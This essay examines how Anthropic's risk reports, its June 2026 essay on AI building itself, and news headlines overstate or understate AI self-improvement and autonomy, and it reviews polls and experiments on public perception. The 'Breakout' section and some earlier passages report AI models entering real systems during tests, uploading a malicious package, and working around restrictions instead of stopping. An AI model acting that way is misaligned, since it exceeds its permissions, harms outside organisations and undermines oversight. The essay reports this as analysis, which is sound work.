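- If the trend continues, progress will probably speed up even further.

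Doubling the rate here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so "effective" scale grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow 9² = 81-fold.

If Anthropic crosses the threshold, it must get a full outside review whenever the public version of its risk report is heavily redacted, and it must show the reviewers a nearly complete version. Crossing doesn't automatically stop development. The company also plans to finish several demanding security and monitoring projects before it crosses. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz judged in August that it wasn't close to finishing them all.

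The policy requires delays in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, in which case it has to match them. Both will be hard to establish, so the main consequences of crossing the line would be extra scrutiny, unfinished projects and bad publicity. These give the company a real incentive to stay below the line, though a weaker one than an automatic pause would.

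Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, and can change the wording. It revised this threshold in April 2026 and again on 8 July. Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make research much faster but other sources of progress run out, leaving the overall pace level. Anthropic's reason was that a level trend gives no reason to expect further acceleration. The reasoning is sensible, but the change also makes the threshold harder to cross, and it took effect a week before 15 July, the date the August risk report covers. Mowshowitz expects companies to rewrite any threshold that they have technically crossed but consider harmless, and thinks they should need much better reasons to do so. In Anthropic's favour, it published the change and its reason.

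Liability also makes companies cautious, but it doesn't always lead them to claim less. Admitting that a model is dangerous could help someone who later sues over the harm it causes, while overstating a model's abilities to investors risks a penalty under securities law. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. That wording protects the company from later complaints that it hid the acceleration or promised it.

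Companies also keep quiet to avoid helping their rivals. Anthropic told METR that it redacted the October acceleration assessment to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports a similar defence by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the scaling policy. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check, but said the details could show other labs how to go faster.

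*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) supports this explanation. It assessed for METR the risk that Anthropic's models would act against people's wishes. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review too, and it removed nothing. If the company mainly wanted to hide embarrassing facts, it would have had an obvious reason to redact a review of its models' misbehaviour. But these reviewers also had fewer secrets to give away, because they had seen only the internal risk report, while the acceleration team had seen internal training data and unreleased models' scores.

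### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Under the scaling policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In the February 2026 report, it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, automating research. METR agreed but considered the report's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was the staff survey that METR found weak. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative, a small error that happened to favour its conclusion. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of evidence from after the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

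METR's more important criticism was that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. By August this was the main question. Anthropic's tests still suggested that its models couldn't replace its researchers. On CoBench, which measures how many of the company's past technical problems a model can trace to their cause, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos Preview scored 54.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. But Axios quoted the company as "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

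In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR found that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

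The evidence could do little to show which side of the line Anthropic was on. If the uncertainty in the 1.97 were only about 10% (one standard deviation), the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 44%. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, so it would presumably have put the chance lower, but it still called a figure above 2 plausible.

The public statement was a mild understatement. It matched the company's best guess but left out its doubts, which suggested more distance from the threshold than the evidence supported. "About 2, and possibly more" would have been just as short. Anthropic's pull quotes in the June essay had also left out caveats, but there the effect was to overstate, making Claude's code sound better than it did in the main text. In both cases the shorter version suited the company, although people who shorten a text tend to cut its qualifications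 anyway.

The understatement mattered less for safety than it might seem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the "early warning threshold". Both judgments can hold because the threshold, a doubling of the normal rate of progress, is far below the danger that most concerns Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's quotations from the August report, that danger is AI research that feeds on itself until effective scale grows by a factor of 10³ to 10¹⁰ in a year. If normal growth is 9 times a year, as in the policy's example, then growth of 10³ is about 3.1 times the normal rate (because 9^3.1 ≈ 1,000), and growth of 10¹⁰ is about 10.5 times.

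Cotra went further than METR and argued in November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She relied mainly on METR's separate estimate that the rate of progress had doubled. That estimate describes October, three months after the period covered by the report, and its baseline is March 2024 to October 2025. The policy requires a comparison with Anthropic's fastest sustained progress before AI helped much. Brinsa notes that the company may have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. If an earlier period was faster, progress at twice the 2024–25 rate could still fall short of the threshold. The requirement about AI's contribution is easier to meet, because the contribution only has to be plausible and METR attributed most of the October increase to AI.

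### Whether the warnings are sincere

People who work at AI companies often reply that they warn about self-improving AI because they are worried about it. Some have given warnings under their own names. The State of AI reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly gave a personal estimate of the risk weeks before the company's share filing. He considered the risk from current models low, but said he was concerned about future systems capable of recursive self-improvement.

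A sincere company and a self-interested one would say many of the same things. Either might warn the public, or ask for a pause on the condition that its rivals pause too. Their statements should differ when being candid would hurt the company.

| Situation | A sincere company | A self-interested company |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the danger to investors | Is as frank as it is with the public | Plays the danger down |
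| Finding its own safety failures | Discloses them | Discloses only those that others would discover |
| Estimating that it is close to a costly threshold | Gives the estimate and the doubts | Reports whichever side of the line suits it |

The prospectus is evidence against Anthropic. Mowshowitz found that it mentioned the risk to human survival only briefly and treated keeping AI under control as a fairly ordinary problem. The June essay, by contrast, warned that people might lose meaningful control over AI development. But prospectuses are formulaic and lawyers help to write them, and Mowshowitz thinks the danger is so great that he would probably find almost any prospectus too mild.

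Anthropic did much better at disclosing its failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* was based on a disclosure in the company's August report. Anthropic also said that agents had worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and that it had accidentally trained on misaligned behaviour. It raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, credited the company with revealing a good deal that it didn't have to. Outsiders can't know what it left out, but a company concerned only with its image would have published much less.

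The evidence from the factor of 2 is mixed. The public wording was what a self-interested company would choose. But Anthropic wrote down its doubts in the private version, which its policy requires it to share in full with at least 200 employees. It also showed that version to METR, knowing that METR would publish its own conclusions.

In February 2026, Nolan recounts, Anthropic dropped its pledge never to train a model without first guaranteeing that its safety measures were adequate. The policy leaves the company free to pause on its own but doesn't require it to. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". Someone who believed that would drop the pledge, but so would someone who only wanted to keep up with competitors, so the decision doesn't help to distinguish the two motives.

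The evidence fits a company whose staff mostly believe their warnings and whose public wording still tends to suit its interests. The two go together easily, because someone who expects AI to build its successors soon, and who trusts their own company to handle this better than its rivals would, has a strong reason to raise a lot of money.

Sincere people also make exaggerated claims, as Lenat did about AM and the developers in METR's trial did about their own speed.

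## What news coverage adds and removes

Most people hear a company's claim only after reporters and editors have rewritten it. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, thinks the research suggests that news coverage leans on industry sources and often takes their claims at face value. Many people in the technology industry think the opposite, that the press is relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". Newer studies don't fully support either view, and none of them traces a claim about AI autonomy from the company to the published story.

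### What studies of AI news found

Some of Nielsen's evidence comes from his own institute, whose researchers found in 2018 that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI centred on an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues later reviewed 30 published studies of AI in the news. Most had found a strong rise in coverage and "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

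Vicsek and colleagues looked for hype more directly, in 208 articles about AI that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article for whether it dwelt more on benefits or costs, whom it quoted, and whether it used the language of hype ("will change the world") or of disappointment. Of the articles, 46% dwelt more on benefits and 37% more on costs. Most used neither kind of language, and disappointment was more common than hype. Hype usually took up only a sentence or two and came from someone in the industry with a stake in the system. More than half the articles discussed AI's shortcomings, and only five mentioned mass unemployment.

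These results are compatible with Brause's review, because an article can be positive about AI without being grandiose. The lean towards benefits also comes from one newspaper, the *Wall Street Journal*, which supplied 100 of the 208 articles. Benefits led in 58% of the *Journal*'s articles. In the other two papers combined, costs led in 46% and benefits in 34%. The *Journal* used no more hype than the others, and ran some pieces attacking hype.

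Of the 52 articles that quoted only people with a stake in the system under discussion, 71% dwelt mainly on benefits, compared with 12% of the 41 articles that quoted nobody with a stake. University researchers counted as having a stake when they described their own systems, and they were also noticeably positive. Part of the gap between the two groups probably comes from the subject, since a story about a new product will usually quote its maker and a story about surveillance will usually quote a politician. Still, 21% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake dwelt mainly on drawbacks, because the journalist supplied the criticism. The share was 38% in the *New York Times* and 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*.

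João Magalhães of Manchester and Rik Smit of Groningen compared AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *de Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's summary, *Less hype, more drama*, the newspapers treated AI as bound to transform society but left open how, rather than simply amplifying hype. They often compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change. Magalhães thinks this coverage still served the big technology companies, because readers who believe a technology is unavoidable have little reason to ask whether anyone should build it.

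In *AI Hype in Journalism*, an editorial for a special issue of *Digital Journalism*, Dodds and colleagues (2026) argue that hype grows out of journalism's own norms, its labour politics and the industry's rhetoric. They also reject the idea that it is just a matter of credulous reporters. Newspapers have their own interests too. Newsrooms have raced to form partnerships with technology companies, according to UMass Amherst's *How AI 'Hype' is Reshaping Journalism in Five Powerful Ways*. Neither work measures how often news stories go beyond their sources.

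There is decent evidence that grandiose language about AI was rarer in leading newspapers than critics supposed. It is less informative about autonomy claims, partly because of how Vicsek and colleagues coded the articles. They recorded a benefit or cost the same way whether the article presented it as possible or certain, unless the article called it unlikely, so "AI could improve itself" and "AI will improve itself" would get the same code. They also defined hype as very positive expectations. A story warning that AI may soon escape human control would therefore count as coverage of a cost, and so as cautious, even if the reporter had accepted a company's most dramatic claim without checking it. Vicsek and colleagues note that others call this "doomsday hype", but found little of it in 2021–22 and think it grew after ChatGPT's release.

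The studies' dates are a bigger limitation. The American sample ends five months before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The three-country study stops in September 2023, and Brause's review appeared that same year. All of this coverage came before companies began announcing that AI wrote most of their code, and the systems it described could do far less than today's.

### Twelve headlines about one essay

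Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026. In its second paragraph, Anthropic writes of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet", and adds that it isn't inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The paragraph gives no date, and a timeline further down the page puts the moment when AI closes the loop at "20XX?". Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and puts its caveat about lines of code immediately after the claim that engineers were merging 8 times as much code.

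None of twelve headlines about the essay includes "not there yet", though "could" conveys some of the same caution in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* and in the headline of Nolan's story for Fortune. "Could soon" is a little stronger than the essay's wording, because something can arrive sooner than institutions are ready for and still be years away. But Anthropic also projected that AI might handle tasks lasting weeks in 2027, so "soon" is a fair reading of the whole essay.

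The Toronto news channel CP24 ran a CNN story under the headline *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself* (2026). The headline turns a possibility into a prediction, since the story's first sentence uses "may soon" and the title in the browser tab uses "could soon". CNN also wrote that, according to Anthropic, the industry was "much closer to self-improving AI than previously expected", but Anthropic's essay compares the pace of progress with how well institutions have prepared, not with an earlier forecast.

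HotHardware's headline, *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, has the strongest wording and puts the whole process in the present tense. The article itself, however, is the most careful of those in the table below.

| Story | Self-improvement in the headline | "Not there yet" | "Not inevitable" | Caveat about lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotHardware | Under way | Kept | Kept | Kept |
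| Scientific American | "Could soon" | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Nolan | "Could soon" | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| The Next Web | Not mentioned | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| CP24 | "Will soon" | Dropped | Dropped | No code figures |

The fourth row is The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). "Its own" could refer to Anthropic, but most readers will probably take it to mean that Claude writes 80% of Claude. The story itself correctly describes code merged at the company. A model like Claude consists mainly of numbers that training produces, not of the code that people and agents merge at Anthropic. Some of that code trains new models, but Anthropic gives no separate figure for it.

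The misreading is close to something that was true of another product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that AI wrote 70 to 90% of code across the company, and that Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code. Claude Code is an ordinary program, so it can literally write its own code. A reader who had seen both stories could easily confuse the two.

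WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026) is clearer, since "production code" suggests that the figure refers to the company's own code. But the headline adds that Anthropic "Targets Full Self-Improving AI", while the essay treats self-improvement as a possibility and supports having the option to slow down. The word "Targets" had little support in June, although it seems better supported since Anthropic's October prospectus.

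### From an option to a freeze

Most of the other headlines are about control. Anthropic wrote that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control" and that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development.

Headlines soon turned the option of a pause into a demand for one. In the story printed by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the company asks labs to "consider" a pause, but the headline, *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control* (2026), omits that word. So does *Anthropic urges AI pause, sees risk of losing control* (2026), the headline Michael West Media in Australia gave the same text. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) and The Journal's *Anthropic calls for global 'pause' of AI development* (2026) describe a request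 for a worldwide pause. The Los Angeles station ABC7, which ran the same CNN story as CP24, called it a "global freeze". The Next Web's headline, though loose about the code, comes closest to describing an option, saying the world needs "a plan to hit the brakes".

The coverage also exaggerated the risk. According to the summary of ABC7's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (2026), the most powerful models "are showing they could escape human control". TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) has almost the same sentence, so the two outlets probably took it from a common source, but that source wasn't the essay. In the essay's nearest passage, Anthropic speculates that the occasional misalignment of today's models could compound over future generations of models that build their successors, until people lose control of them.

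Kanchwala's story in India's Free Press Journal is headlined *'Humans May Soon Lose Control'*. The quotation marks suggest that somebody at Anthropic wrote those words, but they aren't in the essay. In *Skynet scenario*, the German technology site heise online borrowed the name of the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, but it wrote only that AI "may eventually" develop new models independently.

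Anthropic's own people encouraged some of this. Jack Clark, the co-founder who wrote the essay with Marina Favaro, appeared on CNN the evening it came out. Anderson Cooper brought up films in which AI kills people and asked whether that was the worry. Clark replied that the company's staff watch science fiction too, "so it's not lost on us", and moved on to how anyone could control fleets of AI scientists. The essay's title also describes AI building itself, and the essay doesn't explain until its second paragraph that this hasn't happened. *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break?* (Tham, 2026), an opinion piece for the Straits Times, describes the company's message as being that AI "has begun building itself". That misstates the essay's argument, but it is an understandable reading of the title.

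### Errors that reporters inherited

Reporters also repeated some overstatements from the essay. Anthropic describes METR's time horizon as the length of task that models can "reliably complete on their own", and explains only in a footnote that "reliably" means half the time. It also writes that Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, as if the horizon measured how long the model can work. The Next Web repeated both statements without the footnote.

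The Next Web's account of code quality followed the essay's pull quote instead of the more careful main text. It also reported Claude's rise from 51% to 64% in a test of research judgment without mentioning that Anthropic had picked moments when the person had taken a wrong turn, so readers would reasonably conclude that Claude now chooses better than Anthropic's researchers.

This resembles the copying in health news, where stories tended to use the numbers and wording of the press release. It also suggests that where a caveat appears matters. "We are not there yet" is in the second paragraph, and four of the five stories in the table kept it. The warning about lines of code is in the middle of Anthropic's long essay, and only one of the four stories that reported the code figures kept it. The stories were least likely to keep caveats from the footnotes. Five stories are too few to establish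 a rule, and HotHardware's story shows that a reporter can find a caveat wherever it is, but a company that wants reporters to repeat a caveat would do well to put it in the first few lines.

Sceptical coverage can also leave out a company's caveats. Scientific American interviewed Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who thought that AI writing more code showed the technology to be helpful but not "a great leap". The article leaves out Anthropic's own caveat about lines of code, which would have been the best support for his view. The magazine asked Anthropic about the criticism that it had overstated what its systems could do, but got no reply.

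Tom's Hardware asks in the subheading of *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* whether Anthropic's essay is "more marketing hype and bluster", then describes the company as "teaching its AI to build itself". This is close to what Vinsel calls criti-hype, because the writer doubts the company's motives but accepts the boldest version of its claim.

In September, when Anthropic announced that Claude led 26% of its model research, ABC News ran a wire story titled *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). "Helping" was accurate, and it was weaker than the verb HotHardware used in June, although the evidence of Claude's contribution was stronger by September. Headline wording evidently depends on more than the strength of the evidence.

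Coverage of METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before varied in the same way. Chan and Huamani's headline, which described Anthropic as "rapidly accelerating AI development", omits METR's wide range and its limit to well-specified tasks. Lorica's title, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, refers to the speed of the staff instead of the models' improvement, though the article is more careful. Brinsa's title, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, includes both the finding and the main reason for caution. Limited space doesn't fully explain why so few headlines include a caveat.

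### The perceptron and the chatbots

On 8 July 1958 the *New York Times* printed a wire story about a computer that the US Navy expected to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The machine was the perceptron, an early neural network devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. At a demonstration for reporters, an ordinary IBM computer running Rosenblatt's method learned to tell left from right after about 50 attempts.

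The reporters attributed these predictions to the Navy and to Rosenblatt, who thought that such machines could in principle build copies of themselves on an assembly line. Rosenblatt nevertheless blamed the press, comparing it in a 1962 book to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". Some headlines deserved the complaint, but the *Times* mostly reported what its sources had said.

The same story included predictions that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and instantly translate speech from one language into another. Computers now do both, using neural networks that descend from Rosenblatt's idea. The 1958 announcement was still incautious, because the evidence that day was a machine that could tell left from right.

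In 2017 the press, rather than the company, dramatized a Facebook experiment in which researchers trained two chatbots, Alice and Bob, to negotiate over how to divide a set of objects. The bots practised on each other and were rewarded for good deals, and their English drifted into a shorthand that people couldn't follow. Since the researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, they stopped the test and started again, requiring the bots to use standard English.

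Pacheco's *Media Representation of Artificial Intelligence* analysed 17 English-language news stories about the episode from June to September 2017. Facebook's team published its paper on 14 June, and The Atlantic covered it the next day. Over half of the stories appeared more than six weeks later, on 31 July and 1 August. "Shut down" recurred in the headlines, alongside "creepy", "kill" and "pulls plug". Many outlets reported that Facebook had switched the bots off because they were dangerous. One newspaper illustrated its story with a picture from *Terminator*.

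According to Pacheco, about a third of the stories were balanced or accurate under a sensational headline. That share may be a little high. His example is the BBC's "The 'creepy Facebook AI' story", but the BBC was writing about the coverage as well as the bots, and the quotation marks show that "creepy" was other people's word. Pacheco's paper also wrongly describes the bots as a "Generative Pre-trained Transformer", a kind of model that OpenAI introduced a year later. Neither problem affects the paper's most useful finding, which is the timing of the coverage. Reporters who worked from the research paper in June mostly described the research, and the alarming version spread once outlets had one another's stories to follow.

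Anthropic itself raised the possibility of machines that make their own successors, as the developer did in 1958. News outlets then added details that Anthropic hadn't supplied, such as current models showing signs of escape, much as outlets had added details to the 2017 story.

### "Breakout"

In 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had got into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. CNN covered one case in August under the headline *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In September, the Indian Express published *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

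"Hacked" is fair, since Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. "Breakout" is a claim about autonomy, because it suggests that the model escaped confinement by its own efforts. Google's confirmation alone doesn't establish that, because a model can reach an outside system through a gap that people left open.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but people had left them connected to the internet through a misconfiguration, so Claude didn't have to break out of anything to reach those systems.

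Anthropic judged its models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. A reader who pictures an escape would miss the human mistake that made the incidents possible and the model's failure to stop when it had reason to.

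In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The Business Times called this "new AI misbehaviour" in its headline.

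## Effects on the public and on lawmakers

Headlines about models that escape or build themselves do harm if they lead people or governments into mistakes, but it is easy to assume this effect without evidence. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presented a Politico poll as evidence that most Americans were "buying" AI leaders' claims that their technology could destroy humanity. The poll measured fear, but a poll can't establish whether Americans got that fear from AI leaders.

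### American opinion in 2026

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought it was too fast, a quarter thought it was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 points for the whole sample and would be wider for each party, so the Republican majority is less certain than the overall one.

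Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. About three quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which suggests that many people do not simply accept those companies' claims.

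Answers to survey questions can vary widely with the wording, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways. All five found more negative views than positive ones. Each survey recruited people at random. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up to take, because they can be very inaccurate. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew Research Center found 3% when it put the same question to a random sample. The wording of the AI surveys did affect the answers. In Pew's, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% chose the middle option.

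Answers about extinction are less consistent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. That is far below Quinnipiac's 73%, but the two results are compatible, because people can worry about something they think unlikely. Only 6% of Jain's voters listed AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of those polled thought extinction likely but did not list AI. Reports about public opinion can exaggerate too. The headline describes that quarter as not caring, but a voter limited to two choices may care about AI and still put the cost of living first.

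### Why the polls can't show a cause

Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same basic question about AI since 2021, so its results can be compared with the timing of the companies' claims. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The jump came while ChatGPT was spreading, about two years before Amodei forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code. Pew's latest survey began on 22 June 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. The share was two points higher than in 2025, a difference that could be due to chance.

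Similarly, Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. By late September, after the June essay, OpenAI's "research intern" and several disclosures of models breaking into real systems, the share was 53%.

These results are evidence against a large, quick effect on general attitudes, but they provide little evidence about smaller or more specific effects. Some readers may have grown more frightened while others grew more impressed, leaving the total unchanged. Neither question covers what people think AI can do without help, the belief that an autonomy claim should change first.

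Other polls showed a change in opinion when Pew's did not. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a survey by Gallup and Bentley University in which nearly four in ten adults believed AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Gallup (2026) describes this as a cooling after two years of improving attitudes. A year of alarming claims may have made the public more negative, but the rise could also have come from more people encountering AI at work and disliking it.

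Party politics also makes it harder to tell how much press coverage affects public worry about AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The two groups may read different news, or they may follow their politicians. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and a conservative who trusts Trump might worry less for that reason alone. Public worry could also influence the coverage, if editors choose frightening stories because their readers are already frightened.

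Not all countries share the American mood about AI. Diego-Rosell (2026) reports in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that optimism outweighed concern across the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, although worry was high in Western countries.

### What experiments found

An experiment can avoid these problems by randomly assigning what people read. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same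 across groups.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. The effect was modest, but it came from five headlines. On a 10-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 and was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

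Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested the "distraction hypothesis", the idea that talk of extinction draws concern away from the harms AI does now. Only one result supported it. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the 10-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found a difference of 0.11 in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. Participants in every group thought present harms more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi were right to conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, at least among readers. Lawmakers may be different, because hearings on existential risk could take up time that a Senate subcommittee would otherwise spend on present harms.

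Exaggeration often lies in the wording of a claim rather than its subject. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that describing AI in human terms influences how people understand it and what roles they allow it to have. Their review collects 21 concerns about the practice. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language affects public perceptions, which critics usually take for granted.

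Hou and colleagues gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half the readers got a version with humanlike wording. For example, the humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about blame for accidents, losing control of AI, replacing workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society. Another 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks, including one that compared AI's future power to that of nuclear weapons.

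The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the evidence favoured no effect of humanlike wording, and it was inconclusive for the other. The catastrophe articles did change opinions, and for the belief that AI harms society, the data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't.

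That second result is limited. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers became more afraid of losing control of AI, even after they read articles about catastrophe. They also lost confidence in safety testing, but some of that change could come from the questions, which were different before and after the reading and were given to everyone in the same order.

The finding on wording applies directly to sentences like "instrumental in creating itself". In the articles on recommendation systems, one humanlike sentence described the systems as influencing what customers buy, while the edited version said that companies "use them to strongly influence" those purchases. Readers of the two versions didn't divide the blame for accidents between developer and AI any differently. Critics of humanlike language can fairly answer that one session doesn't represent years of reading about AI well,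 and Hou and colleagues agree that a slow effect is possible. But if a single article misleads people, it probably does so mostly through what it claims the system did.

### Who gets the blame

Autonomy claims are about what a system did by itself, which changes people's judgments a good deal. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), about 160 people each read one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. The stories differ in who made the decisions. In the first two, the user wants money. In the third, the AI decides on its own to get money because money could increase its influence over society. Participants rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100.

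| Story | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Role as cause: AI | Role as cause: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User sets the goal and tells the AI to hack the banks | 47 | 87 | 62 | 82 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack the banks | 74 | 50 | 80 | 51 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the method | 73 | 49 | 78 | 48 |

Participants blamed the user less and the AI more when the AI chose the method. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference, although the study could have missed a small one because each group had only about 50 people. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) similarly proposes that in workplace teams of humans and AI, people hold the human more responsible because they see the AI as having less freedom to act.

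It was reasonable for the participants to blame the user less when the user didn't suggest the crime. But a false description will produce the wrong judgment just as reliably. Even a modest exaggeration could be enough, such as reporting that a model chose its methods when people had specified them. In the spying operation that Anthropic reported, the hackers picked the targets and approved each serious step. A reader who knows only that AI did 80 to 90% of the campaign may well blame Claude for the hackers' decisions.

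A company would be unwise to exaggerate its model's autonomy in the hope of escaping blame. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants rated it as a strong cause of the harm. Including the developer lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI.

### What senators repeated

No experiment has tested how autonomy claims affect lawmakers. The best evidence is *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), a close reading of what senators said at six hearings on AI. A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held the hearings in 2023 and 2024, and they included about 15 hours of testimony. Leach counts ten witnesses from industry but gives the total once as 21 and once as 16, so industry's share was between about 48% and 63%.

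Leach found that senators often repeated the industry's hopes without its qualifications. In the first hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he hoped AI would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." In the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said that "there are enormously productive uses" and gave curing cancer as an example, without Altman's qualification. Headlines about Anthropic's essay similarly omitted the words "not there yet."

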